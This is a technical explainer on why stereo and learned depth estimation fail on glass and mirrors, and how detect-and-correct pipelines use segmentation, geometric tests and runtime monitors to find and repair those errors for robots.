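# Detecting and correcting known failure inputs in learned depth perception

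## Why glass defeats stereo depth, and the parts of a detect-and-correct pipeline

In computer vision, depth perception means estimating how far each visible point in a scene is from the camera. Robots need it to grasp objects and avoid walls. The estimates come from a base model, which is either a neural network trained on images with known distances or a depth camera with the software that converts its raw signal into distances.

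Base models work well on most surfaces and fail predictably on a few. A known failure input is a kind of input, such as glass, a mirror or sun glare, that engineers already know the base model gets wrong. The term is narrower than "out-of-distribution input", which covers any input unlike the training data. Knowing where the model fails makes a modest repair possible. A detect-and-correct pipeline finds the part of the image that the base model gets wrong, replaces the depth there with the output of a separate step, and leaves the rest unchanged. The separate step can be plain geometry, with no learning. Glass in front of a stereo camera is the best-studied case, and the failure follows almost directly from how stereo works.

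### Depth from two images

A stereo camera is a pair of cameras side by side. Software warps the two images so that any scene point falls on the same row in both. The point sits further to the left in the right-hand image, and that shift, in pixels, is its disparity. Disparity shrinks toward zero as points get farther away.

The exact relation comes from similar triangles. Let f be the focal length in pixels, b the baseline (the distance between the cameras), and Z the depth of a point that lies a distance X to the side of the left camera. The left camera images the point at fX/Z and the right camera at f(X − b)/Z. The difference between the two positions is the disparity, fb/Z, and so

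depth = focal length × baseline / disparity.

Zama Ramirez, Costanzino and colleagues (2023) use this conversion in *Booster*, a dataset of shiny and transparent scenes. Calibration fixes the focal length and the baseline once. Only the disparity remains uncertain, and it depends on pairing the right pixels.

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 5 cm, the disparity in pixels is 35 divided by the depth in metres. A drinking glass at 0.50 m should give a disparity of 70 pixels, and a wall just behind it at 0.60 m gives 58.3. If the software matches the wall's texture where it shows through the glass, it computes a depth of 0.60 m, which is 10 cm too far. An ordinary one-pixel matching error at the glass's distance changes the depth by only about 7 mm. The 0.60 m reading is also plausible, because there is a wall at that depth.

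### Why the match lands on the wrong surface

Stereo software finds disparities by comparing each pixel of the left image with candidates on the same row of the right image. Older programs compare small patches of brightness. Newer ones use a network such as RAFT-Stereo, which Zama Ramirez and colleagues used to make their labels. It computes a list of features for each pixel, scores every candidate pair by the dot product of their lists, and refines its disparity map over repeated steps. Both approaches assume that a point on a surface looks similar from both cameras. This is true of matt surfaces, which scatter light evenly in all directions, but not of glass.

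Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *ClearDepth*, write the brightness of a pixel on a transparent object as a mixture:

I = αT + (1 − α)B,

where T is the light refracted through the object, B the contribution of the background, and α a number between 0 and 1. Very little in this sum is texture that belongs to the glass. Stereo matching looks for the disparity d at which I_left(x) and I_right(x − d) differ least, and behind a thin clear pane that disparity is the wall's. A better optimizer would only find the wall more reliably. A curved drinking glass adds a further complication, because it bends the light on its way to the two cameras by different amounts, and the best match can then correspond to no surface at all.

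Reflection breaks the assumption in another way. A highlight is an image of a lamp, so its position on the glass changes with the viewpoint. In a flat mirror, the two cameras can match the reflected room well, but the depth they produce is that of a virtual room behind the mirror. Zama Ramirez and colleagues doubt that matching pixels can recover a mirror's depth at all. They sort materials into four classes of difficulty, according to how closely a reflected or transmitted object still resembles a real one. Frosted glass is in the second-easiest class, while clear glass is in the hardest, along with mirrors, because a cleaner pane produces a more convincing false match.

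A common safeguard is to run the matching twice, from left to right and from right to left, and discard pixels where the two results disagree. This removes many ordinary errors, but it helps little when a clear pane stands in front of a wall, because both runs match the wall and give its depth instead of the pane's.

### Cameras that supply their own light

Many depth cameras project infrared light instead of relying on ambient light. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) divides them into two families. Structured-light cameras project a known pattern, which gives the software something to match even on a blank wall, and time-of-flight cameras emit light and measure either its round-trip time or its phase shift. Another design, active stereo, adds a projected pattern to an ordinary pair of cameras.

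Depth sensors that emit their own light all handle blank walls better than plain stereo does. On glass, part of that light passes through and reflects back from whatever is behind. *MAROON* (2024), a comparison of radio and optical depth sensors, found large errors from near-infrared time-of-flight on visually transparent objects. On a mirror, the same kind of sensor gave the depth of the first weakly scattering object the light hit after reflecting. Light that reaches the camera by several paths can also distort the pattern that active stereo depends on.

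Depth sensors differ in how badly glass and reflective surfaces affect them. *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (2022) found that active stereo was clearly more accurate on glass and reflective objects than either kind of time-of-flight camera, although its depth maps were blurrier and sparser. *Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) tested two generations of Microsoft's Kinect camera on a whiteboard mounted on a turntable. Stray reflected light affected the structured-light version much less than the time-of-flight version, but the structured-light camera returned many invalid pixels at shallow angles, which almost disappeared above 15 degrees. Changing the sensor can therefore change how much of the glass is measured incorrectly and what form the errors take, but they still need to be corrected.

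### Missing depth and wrong depth

*ClearGrasp* (Sajjan, Moore and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two types of depth error on transparent objects. In a Type I error, the sensor returns no depth, often because of a highlight. In a Type II error, it returns a plausible but wrong depth, typically that of the surface behind the object.

Missing depth is easy to detect because the pixel is empty, and standard methods, known as depth completion, can fill the hole from its surroundings. Wrong depth leaves no hole to fill, and as Sajjan and colleagues observe, a completion method treats the false value as a measurement and spreads it.

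In *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) split 917 indoor images with glass into easy and hard ones by how far the raw sensor depth was from the true depth. PriorDA, a network that refines a given depth map, had an average relative error of about 4% on the easy images and about 38% on the hard ones. In the hard examples inspected, its output stayed close to the false sensor values. Not all of the gap is due to wrong values rather than missing ones, because the images were split by the size of the error, not its type, and the hard images also contain larger panes.

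Programs that use depth maps do no better at detecting these errors. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 1,011 images of mirrors and other reflective surfaces from 525 scenes. Depth maps usually help such models with spatial questions, but here they brought no consistent benefit and severely worsened answers about collision risk.

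### Rare inputs and ambiguous inputs

Learned models fail on glass for two reasons that are easy to confuse, and only one of them yields to more data.

One reason stereo networks fail on glass is that few real training images have correct depth labels there, because the sensors that supply the labels also fail on glass. Rendered images do have correct labels, but Zama Ramirez and colleagues judged them too unrealistic for networks trained on them to generalise to real scenes. They instead labelled 85 real indoor scenes. In each, they photographed the objects, painted every shiny or transparent surface, projected random colour patterns onto the paint, and computed depth from up to a hundred further image pairs. They expect that enough properly labelled samples would make a network robust.

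The other reason is that the correct depth is ambiguous. A line of sight through a window meets two visible surfaces, but a depth map stores only one depth per pixel. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, argue that the label on such a pixel is a convention, not a fact about the scene. Ultrasound measures the distance to the pane, a laser scanner's beam may pass through it, and in synthetic data the label depends on the renderer's settings.

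One test of whether a model estimates depth to the glass or to the background behind it uses 3,161 photographs of glass scenes, with two points marked in each. Annotators recorded which point is nearer when depth is measured to the glass, and which is nearer when it is measured to the background. The two answers conflict in 1,378 of the pairs, so the order in a model's depth map shows which surface it followed. Depth Anything v1-L, a large network that estimates depth from a single image, matched the background in 95.2% of these pairs. Its successor, v2-L, matched the glass in 65.3%. Both models were right more than 96% of the time where the two answers agree, so neither is generally poor at ordering depths.

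Training data appear to drive the difference. The version of v2-L tuned on indoor scenes matched the glass in 69.6% of the conflicting pairs, while the version tuned on outdoor scenes matched the background in 63.8%. The general v2-L could also be switched without retraining. When Xu and colleagues gave it an edge-filtered copy of the image, its output matched the background in 84.1% of the pairs. All these models work from single images, and every photograph came from one glass dataset, so the percentages do not carry over to stereo. The evidence for stereo is weaker. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) reports that a modified FoundationStereo, a large stereo network, mostly matches the first surface although nothing in its training data enforces this. The evidence is a set of images selected because the modification made a visible difference.

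More data can change a model's predictions on ambiguous inputs, but only by changing its convention for which surface's depth to report. Some newer models, such as those in *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) and *SeeGroup* (2026), predict a depth for every surface along the ray instead of a single depth, but someone still has to choose which depth to act on.

### Which surface the task needs

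A moving robot needs the depth of the nearest surface, even if that surface is glass. Zheng and colleagues recorded the lobbies of two campus buildings with an iPhone's depth sensor, built maps from the recordings, and ran a route planner in one lobby. The map from raw depth showed the glass doors as open space, so the planned route risked a collision, while the map from corrected depth showed them as obstacles and the route avoided them. This test compared planned routes on a map and did not involve a robot driving through the building. Zama Ramirez and colleagues also label only the nearest surface, because it is the critical one in driving, obstacle avoidance and manipulation.

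Warehouse robots sometimes need the depth of what lies behind a transparent or translucent surface, rather than the depth of the surface itself. In *Depth Estimation Through Translucent Surfaces*, a study from Amazon Robotics, Dai, Lou and colleagues consider shelves whose contents sit behind translucent elastic bands, and goods in soft plastic bags. A robot that has to judge how much room is left behind a band can't use the depth of the band. Bags make products look larger than they are, and the researchers calculated that ignoring soft transparent plastic would save 7.17% of the volume across 54,076 objects. A gripper cannot push through hard plastic, so there the robot needs the depth of the packaging.

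For the shelves, the team captured the true depth with an active stereo sensor before attaching the bands. They then compared base models that had never seen bands with models trained on images of real bands, and with models trained on images that had artificial bands drawn in. They also tried an edit at run time, in which a separate network paints the bands out of the image before it reaches the unchanged base model. The mean errors on real shelves, in centimetres, were these:

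| Model | No bands | Bands | Bands painted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image, base | 0.91 | 5.84 | 3.25 |
| Stereo, base | 0.88 | 4.26 | 3.27 |
| Single-image, trained on real bands | 0.92 | 1.00 | – |
| Stereo, trained on real bands | 1.12 | 0.89 | – |
| Single-image, trained on drawn bands | 1.01 | 3.11 | – |
| Stereo, trained on drawn bands | 0.86 | 2.01 | – |

Painting out the bands removed 44% of the single-image model's error and 23% of the stereo model's. (The study's text gives 6% for stereo, which does not match its own table.) Training on real bands worked far better. On these shelves, the surface to measure is always the one behind the band, so there is no ambiguity to resolve, and the training data only has to make up for how rare the bands are.

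With plastic packaging, the task alone does not determine whether a model should ignore the plastic or keep it. The training images were simulated, two thirds with soft plastic to ignore and one third with hard plastic to keep. Training on them cut the single-image model's error from 0.80 to 0.46 cm but raised the stereo model's from 2.79 to 3.65 cm. Dai and colleagues suspect that a network built on matching cannot easily tell when to disregard a match it has found. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

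In a robot trial on five shelves, each 39% full, the robot stored 54 items using depth-based estimates of free space, compared with 37 using estimates from flat image outlines. The gain is large, but the trial was small. It compared having depth behind the bands with having no depth, so it provides little evidence about how corrected depth compares with uncorrected depth.

### One glass through the pipeline

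The parts of a detect-and-correct pipeline are easiest to see in the worked example, where the glass stands on a table at 0.50 m and the wall is at 0.60 m.

The base model produces a depth map of the whole scene, with correct depths for the table and the wall. Inside the outline of the glass, most pixels have a depth of 0.60 m, and a few have no value where a highlight falls.

The detector then checks the image for known failure inputs and outputs a mask, the set of pixels it marks as unreliable. Since 0.60 m looks like good depth, the detector has to use other evidence, such as the outline of the glass in the colour image, its highlights, and the way it distorts the wall. The detector can miss a failure input by leaving it unmarked, or raise a false alarm by marking an ordinary input.

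The pipeline then applies a decision rule to determine whether to keep the base model's depth, correct it, or stop. The simplest rule is to correct whatever the mask covers. A more careful rule might also consider the detector's confidence, the size of the mask, or the task. For example, if the object were a soft plastic bag instead of glass and the robot needed the contents, 0.60 m could be the right answer, and correcting it would do harm.

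The corrector deletes the depth values inside the mask and fills in new ones, leaving the rest of the base model's depth map unchanged. It might start from the trusted depth of the table where the foot of the glass touches it, then extend the surface upwards along the glass's estimated slope, placing the front of the glass at about 0.50 m. A corrector counts as non-learned if it computes depth by geometry or optimization, even if a network supplies some of its inputs. ClearGrasp is non-learned in this sense because it uses optimization to join learned slope estimates.

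If a box in front of the glass hides its foot, no trusted depth connects to the masked region any more, and the corrector has nothing to start from. Sajjan and colleagues found that the depth of such an enclosed region can come out as a random value. The system then needs a fallback, which is what it does when it can trust neither the base model nor the corrector. It can stop, look again from another angle, or hand over to a person.

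### Measuring the error

Evaluating such a pipeline requires separate measures for depth and for the mask. Suppose the glass covers 1,000 pixels, of which 600 are assigned the depth of the wall behind it, which is 10 cm too far, and 400 are off by 1 cm.

The mean absolute error is the average size of the error, here 6.4 cm. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, here 7.8 cm, and gives large errors more weight. Relative error divides each error by the true depth. Zheng and colleagues average it over pixels, while Sajjan and colleagues take the median, so the two measures are not interchangeable. In the example, the mean would be 12.8% and the median 20%.

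Another measure is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a given ratio of the true depth. A pixel counts as correct if the larger of the two depths divided by the smaller is below a threshold, usually 1.05, 1.10 or 1.25. The wall reading has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, so it fails at 1.10 but passes at 1.25. A depth map that misses the glass altogether would therefore score 100% at 1.25, which makes that threshold nearly useless for objects close to their background. Stereo studies often count bad pixels instead, meaning those whose disparity is wrong by more than, say, 2 pixels. The wall match is off by 11.7 pixels, so it counts as bad.

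Each of these scores also depends on which pixels it includes. Sajjan and colleagues normally score only the transparent objects, while Zheng and colleagues score the entire image. If the glass fills 5% of the image and the depth is perfect everywhere else, the mean absolute error of 6.4 cm on the glass falls to 0.32 cm over the whole image.

Recall is the share of true failure pixels that the detector marks. Intersection over union is the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by their combined area. If the detector marks 1,500 pixels and 960 of them are among the 1,000 glass pixels, recall is 96%, but intersection over union is 960 / 1,540, or 0.62. ClearGrasp's detector scored about the same, with 96.3% and 0.63, on real images of objects it had trained on in simulation. An unmarked glass pixel keeps the depth of the wall and can also cause errors in the corrector's output, whereas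 a wrongly marked wall pixel loses a good reading that the corrector may be able to rebuild. Sajjan and colleagues therefore regard a recall above 95% as critical.

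## Detecting transparent objects and other known failure inputs

A recall of 95% is hard to reach because clear glass has almost no appearance of its own. The pixels inside a pane depend on whatever is behind it, so glass regions follow no fixed pattern, as *Don't worry about mistakes! Glass Segmentation Network via Mistake Correction* (2023) explains. A detector therefore has to use indirect evidence. One kind of detector is a network that learns from labelled photographs which surroundings, edges and reflections usually accompany glass. Another tests whether the measurements obey the geometry of ordinary opaque surfaces. A third gives a general score for how confident the base model is or how unfamiliar the input is.

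### Segmentation trained on labelled photographs

Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, in this case "glass" or "background". Annotators outline the glass in several thousand photographs, and training adjusts a network until its labels match their outlines. The trained network needs only a colour image, so a false depth reading cannot affect its labels.

Networks that detect glass rely on different visual cues. *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (Ojala, Ellison and Chen, 2026) reviews several, including GSDNet, which uses reflections, VBNet, which uses blur, and TransLab, which uses the borders of the glass. TransLab was introduced with Trans10K, a dataset of over 10,000 real photographs that separates movable objects, such as cups, from fixed ones, such as windows. TransLab's successor, Trans2Seg, is a transformer, a type of network that relates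 every part of an image to every other part. *TransGraspNet* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trans2Seg's method as a dictionary lookup, in which the network compares a learned entry for each category with the features across the image. Trans4Trans develops this approach further for navigation.

Two networks from 2026 build on large general-purpose models. Ojala and colleagues' L+GNet runs DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled images, alongside a smaller network trained on glass. *Glass Surface Detection Grounded in 3D Visual Geometry* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from VGGT, a model that reconstructs scenes in 3D. VGGT on its own reconstructs the background and leaves out the pane. Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the depth inside each labelled pane with values interpolated from its surroundings, and trained the network to predict this corrected geometry along with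 the mask.

Benchmarks for glass detection usually report overlap but not recall. Many also report the balanced error rate, which *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Meets Glass* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines as the average of the share of glass pixels that the detector misses and the share of other pixels that it wrongly marks as glass. The share of missed glass pixels can be at most twice the balanced error rate, which gives a minimum for recall. For example, L+GNet's balanced error rate of 2.33% on the GDD dataset means that its recall is at least 95.3%.

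The table gives intersection over union on four datasets of glass surfaces and the lowest recall on GDD consistent with the published error rate. All values are percentages.

| Network | GDD | GSD | HSO | Trans10K-Stuff | Recall on GDD, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, as released in 2023 | 48.5 | 50.6 | – | – | 47.8 |
| TransLab | 81.6 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
| Trans2Seg | 84.4 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 85.3 |
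| SAM 2 | 82.7 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| SAM 3 | 92.9 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 93.9 |
| GlassWizard (2025) | 93.3 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| L+GNet (2026) | 95.1 | 93.8 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| VGGT-based network (2026) | 95.6 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |

The last five networks in the table were trained on the combined training images of all four datasets. This apparently applies to SAM 2 and SAM 3, since Lu and colleagues report retraining every competing method. The two best networks each lead on two datasets. Trans2Seg, a standard reference in robotics papers, is now about ten points or more behind them on every dataset.

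Lu and colleagues' tests suggest that training on glass contributes more to their result than 3D geometry, which they credit. Overlap on the combined test images fell only from 93.2% to 92.3% when they replaced VGGT's image encoder with SAM 3's, and only to 93.0% when they removed the corrected depth and 3D points. It fell to 88.3% when they froze the encoder, so that only the later layers learned from the glass photographs.

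These test photographs all come from the same collections as the training photographs, so results on unseen datasets are more informative for a robot in a new building. Lu and colleagues tested their network directly on three unseen datasets and found overlaps of 97.4% on video frames, 95.7% on images collected with a thermal camera, and 81.2% on images collected with a depth camera. The corresponding lower bounds on recall are 96.1%, 91.6% and 85.9%. The video result is better than any on the four familiar datasets, so datasets evidently differ a great deal in difficulty, and a good score on one unseen dataset does not guarantee a good score on another. *RefGlass-GS* (2026) tested three older segmenters on building façades. GhostingNet, which relies on the faint double reflection from a pane's front and back faces, covered one façade fairly completely but made errors along the edges of the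 glass.

Ojala and colleagues report that detection remains hard when a frame looks suitable for glass but the pane itself is almost invisible. The network sometimes marks the whole image as glass, as if the camera were looking through a window. Posters and tape on a pane can also cause errors, as can objects whose position in front of or behind the glass is unclear. Nearly all of the network's confidence values lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, which complicates choosing a threshold. Lu and colleagues show a failure on a windshield so close to the camera that too little of the surroundings is visible.

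A table-top robot's gripper needs a separate mask for each glass, but the networks in the table mark all glass as a single region. Hu and colleagues started from Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects individually, trained it on Trans10K, and then refined it on more than 5,000 images of laboratory scenes. Textures behind the glass leaked into its masks, leaving blurred edges or holes. Adding a contour branch and a mechanism that suppresses background clutter raised its average precision, a combined score for finding and outlining objects, from 72.5% to 78.5%. A separate score for outline accuracy rose from 48.2% to 65.3%.

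Locating glass is easier than measuring its depth. In *EGSA-PT*, Omotara, Tousi and colleagues (2025) trained one network on synthetic images to do both. Its masks had a mean overlap of 92.4% with the true masks, but its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.05 of the true value for only 52.8% of the pixels on transparent objects. A detect-and-correct pipeline is possible because the mask can be good where the depth is poor.

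Mirrors need their own labels. MirrorNet, an early mirror segmenter, looks for a contrast between the content inside and outside the mirror's edge. The best overlap among the networks Han and colleagues compared was 80.3% on the MSD dataset and 66.8% on PMD. Those figures date from 2022 or earlier and are well below the current scores for glass.

### Whether Segment Anything still misses glass

Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, is a general segmenter that outlines every object it can find without naming any of them. Han and colleagues tested it in a way that favored SAM. For each photograph, they compared all of its masks with the true outline of the glass and kept the best one. Even so, the overlap was only 48.5% on the glass dataset GDD, where EBLNet, a network trained on glass, scored 88.2%. Judging from SAM's published scores, the selected masks covered roughly half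 of the glass and very little else, so its errors were mostly missed glass. It often outlined an object behind the glass instead.

SAM's results on mirrors were mixed. It scored 51.6% on MSD, far below the specialised networks, but 64.8% on PMD, close to the best of them. Han and colleagues note that PMD has more mirrors photographed from a distance, which have clearer borders.

*SAM 3* (2025) introduces a successor that lets a user request a category by name in a text prompt. Its overlap of 87% to 93% in the table shows that the architecture can segment glass well, but apparently only after training on labelled glass. The result does not show how the released model would respond to the prompt "glass". Other researchers have continued to add training or a second model to help SAM 3 with these materials. *SAM3-UNet* (2025) adapts it to mirrors by training on 3,063 photographs from MSD and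 5,096 from PMD. *SeeClear* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) first locates the transparent object with Trans4Trans, then passes the location to SAM 3, which draws a more precise outline.

The 2023 finding therefore holds for the original SAM without extra training, but not for SAM 3 after training on glass. These studies don't establish whether it holds for SAM 3 as released. An engineer who wants to use SAM 3 without extra training should first measure its recall on photographs of the actual site.

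### Holes and failed cross-checks

Physical tests need little or no training, because they check for measurements that an ordinary opaque surface would not produce. The simplest test looks for holes in the depth map, which can appear where glass deflects the depth camera's light. *TransCut* (Xu, Nagahara and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier work that used these holes and the colour image to segment glass objects. But holes also appear on dark surfaces and at object edges, and the more dangerous Type II errors leave no hole.

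Checking for disagreement between left-to-right and right-to-left matching also misses a clean pane in front of a wall. It raises false alarms around opaque objects, because each camera sees a strip of background beside the object that the other camera cannot see. For this reason, *TransCut* uses a check of this kind to find the edges where one object hides another.

Two cameras give one horizontal shift per pixel, and every positive shift corresponds to some depth, so a single clean match can't show that glass has bent the light. A physical test for this bending needs more information, such as the position of the surface behind the glass or additional viewpoints.

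### The table-plane test

*A Novel Stereoscopic Cue for Figure-Ground Segregation of Semi-Transparent Objects* (Phillips, Derpanis and Daniilidis, 2011) uses the table's position to supply the missing information. From that position, the software can predict how every point on the table should shift between the two images. Where the prediction fails, something is either standing on the table or bending the light from it. The test has five steps.

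1. Compute an ordinary disparity map. The glass spoils part of it, but most of the table comes out correctly.
2. Fit a plane to the map with RANSAC, a method that repeatedly fits a plane to a few randomly chosen points and keeps the one that agrees with the most other points.
3. Calculate where each table point in one image should appear in the other. In images aligned row by row this is simple, because the inverse of depth varies linearly across the image of a plane. The table's disparity is therefore d(x, y) = px + qy + r, where the fitted plane determines p, q and r.
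4. Use these disparities to warp the right image so that it should coincide with the left one.
5. Subtract the two images. The discrepancy at each pixel is D(x, y) = |I_left(x, y) − I_right(x − d(x, y), y)|.

Phillips and colleagues use the general form of step 3, a homography, which maps one view of a plane to another even when the images are not aligned.

With the stereo camera from the earlier example, a table point at a depth of 0.70 m should have a disparity of 35 / 0.70 = 50 pixels. If nothing is in the way, the left pixel and the right pixel 50 places further left show the same spot, and D is close to zero. Suppose a drinking glass in front of that spot bends the two lines of sight differently, so that the two pixels show points on the table 3 pixels apart. If the brightness of the wood grain changes by 10 levels per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, D is about 30. On a plain white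 table, the same glass gives a D of nearly zero because the two points look the same.

The test therefore needs a visible, textured, matt plane behind the glass, and glass that bends light noticeably. A thin flat pane shifts the view so little that the table still matches between the two images, and the test misses the pane. Highlights help because they usually appear in different places in the two images.

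False alarms are common. If the line of sight meets an opaque box at 0.60 m instead of the table at 0.70 m, the true disparity is 58.3 pixels, more than 8 pixels from the prediction, so the box produces as clear a mismatch between the images as the glass does. Strips of table visible to only one camera also produce a mismatch. One way to tell the box from the glass is to search for another disparity at which the images agree. A textured box has one, but a curved glass often does not.

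Phillips and colleagues instead compared the discrepancy image with 3D models of known glassware. For each possible position on the table, they computed the outline the object would produce, added up the discrepancy inside it, and subtracted the discrepancy in a narrow band around it. The subtraction prevents a small outline from scoring well just because it lies inside a large bright patch. The search covered 1,000 to 3,000 positions and took just under 10 seconds per object.

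The method was tested on a scene with five glass objects and a textbook. When candidate positions were ranked by score, the correct one came first for the wine glass and the glass sphere, third for the drinking glass and the mug, and eighth for the bowl. The correct positions were accurate to within about 11 mm on the table. These results show that the signal exists, but one scene is far too little to estimate recall reliably. The search also assumed upright, round objects of roughly known shape.

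### More viewpoints, polarization and second sensors

*TransCut* does without the table by using more viewpoints. Its camera is a light-field camera, which captures a 5 × 5 grid of slightly different views in one shot. When the viewpoint moves by (s, t), the image of a point on a matt surface moves by an amount (Δu, Δv) in proportion. The measurements from all the views therefore satisfy one linear equation,

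n₁s + n₂t + n₃Δu + n₄Δv = 0.

The software finds the coefficients that fit best and records the remaining error. This error is small for a matt background but large for glass, which bends each line of sight differently. It is also large at edges where one object hides another, so a second check identifies these edges by comparing forward and backward matches across the views. An optimization step then combines both results into a mask, favouring boundaries that follow the detected edges.

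This requires no labelled photographs, but in the experiments every view had to contain the whole object, the background had to be richly textured, and reflections had to be weak. Seven transparent objects stood about 50 cm from the camera, in front of seven different backgrounds a further metre away. Thin flat panes are hard to detect because, as with the table-plane test, mild distortion can pass as ordinary background. Flat mirrors are even harder to detect because their reflections shift between views exactly as a real room behind the mirror would, leaving no contradiction in the geometry.

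Polarization can also help detect glass. Light that glass reflects or refracts tends to vibrate more strongly in one direction, and a camera with polarizing filters can measure this. The effect depends on the viewing angle and disappears when the camera faces the pane directly. *GEM* (2024) argues that networks built around additional cues such as reflection, polarization or depth rely on them too heavily and generalise poorly.

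A second sensor can reveal a pane of glass if it responds to glass differently from the first. For example, a large difference between ultrasound and laser scanner readings suggests glass. The sensors need careful alignment, and ultrasound gives only a coarse location. An extra sensor also does not always improve a segmentation network. On the thermal-camera dataset, Lu and colleagues obtained 95.7% overlap from colour alone, compared with 93.8% for a 2023 network that also used the thermal images. The thermal network had a slightly lower balanced error rate, at 4.1% against 4.2%. The comparison also reflects three years of progress in network design, so it does not show whether thermal images help.

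### Why a confidence score can miss the glass

A general score is meant to flag unreliable depth estimates whatever the cause, without detecting glass specifically. A stereo program can score each pixel by how closely the two images match at the chosen disparity and how much worse they match at other disparities. A neural network can output a confidence score with its depth estimate. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input lies from the training data, often using the network's internal features. These scores are attractive because one method might cover glass, glare, fog and failures that nobody thought to list.

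They fail in the worked example because the matching score is high even through the clear glass. At the wall's disparity, the two images agree almost as well there as they do on the bare wall beside it, and no other disparity does better. The score correctly indicates that both cameras saw the same piece of wall, but the robot needed the distance to the glass.

Learned confidence can have the same problem. VGGT learns a confidence C for each pixel by minimising Ce − log C plus a term for depth gradients, where e is the difference between the predicted depth and the training label. Ignoring the gradient term, the loss for a given e is lowest at C = 1/e, so the model learns to give high confidence where its predictions are usually close to the labels. If the labels on windows give the depth of the background, a model that has learned to match them will predict the background depth with high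 confidence.

An out-of-distribution score may not help either. Photographs of rooms with windows or glasses on tables are common, so an image can be in-distribution even when its predicted depth is wrong.

### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turn this mismatch into a general argument. They consider monitors, components that reject a network's unsafe outputs while it is running. For a network f and a correct answer Ω(x), they define the network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

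D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect monitor accepts every input that the network handles correctly and rejects all others. A perfect out-of-distribution detector instead rejects every input that differs from the training data, so it needlessly rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly and accepts familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

The boundary between familiar and out-of-distribution inputs is also hard to define. In one of their examples, a classifier labels 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after the mildest artificial brightening and 37.9% after the strongest. No level of brightening marks the point at which the images become out-of-distribution. However, labelled data makes it easy to check whether each answer is right.

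To measure the effect of this mismatch, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. They paired each of three image-classification datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 cases. In the 18 cases where the unfamiliar images belonged to entirely new categories, the detector's median recall for the network's errors was below 93%. Recall was lower for altered images and for images designed to fool the network, and in those cases the detector also rejected many correct answers.

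The choice of goal also changed which real monitor looked best. A method called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out when the researchers scored monitors on detecting unfamiliar data. When they built a simple version of it without the training images the network had misclassified, its average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%. The improvement was small but statistically significant.

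These experiments were on classifying images, where an answer is either right or wrong, but depth needs a tolerance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the argument to vision-based aircraft landing, defines the scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. This definition also works for depth. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the 600 glass pixels that received the wall's depth are outside the model's scope, while the 400 pixels with an error of 1 cm are inside it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by the model errors they reject, and notes that models usually make some errors even on their training data.

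*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a model's output when the internal features it normally depends on are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. This could catch some failures that other scores miss. It is less promising when the model cleanly matches a wall seen through glass, because the wall's features are present.

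The argument of Guérin and colleagues also applies to glass segmentation, because the outline of the glass is only a stand-in for the pixels with wrong depth. Frosted glass may give good stereo depth, and some base models already report the front surface of many clear panes. In these cases, even a perfect glass mask would mark pixels that need no correction. A refracted patch or a reflection can also spoil depth outside the outline. Labelled failures are available for segmentation, whereas Guérin and colleagues considered monitors built without any examples of unsafe inputs. As well as overlap with the glass outline, tests of a detector should measure what share of the depth errors falls inside the mask and how much good depth the mask removes.

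### Choosing detectors for a table and for a building

A table-top robot has nearly ideal conditions for the plane test because the table is in view, its position is easy to measure, and most of the glassware is curved. A network that outlines each object separately is still the better main detector, because it also works on a plain table and gives the gripper individual objects to grasp. It should train on photographs of the robot's own glassware, since benchmark scores for windows and doors are a poor guide to performance on cups. A table-top detector can score far lower, as ClearGrasp did with an overlap of 0.63 on real images of familiar objects.

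The plane test and the depth holes can then add pixels that the network missed. If the network misses 5% of the glass pixels and the plane test misses 40%, marking every pixel that either one finds reduces the misses to 2% if their errors are independent. They will not be fully independent, because a thin, clean glass on a plain surface is hard for both. In the worst case, the plane test finds nothing new and the misses stay at 5%. Combining the detectors also combines their false alarms, so the software has to remove opaque objects from the plane test's results first. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but raise the misses to at least 40%.

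The plane test is of little use in a building with glass walls, because the panes are flat and thin, the background is usually not a known plane, and the depth behind the glass can be complete and consistent. A network trained on windows, doors and mirrors is the natural choice for the camera. The network of Lu and colleagues takes about 117 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 12 cm. The robot should also detect the pane from a distance and keep it on its map, because the frame and other surroundings may no longer be visible close to the glass.

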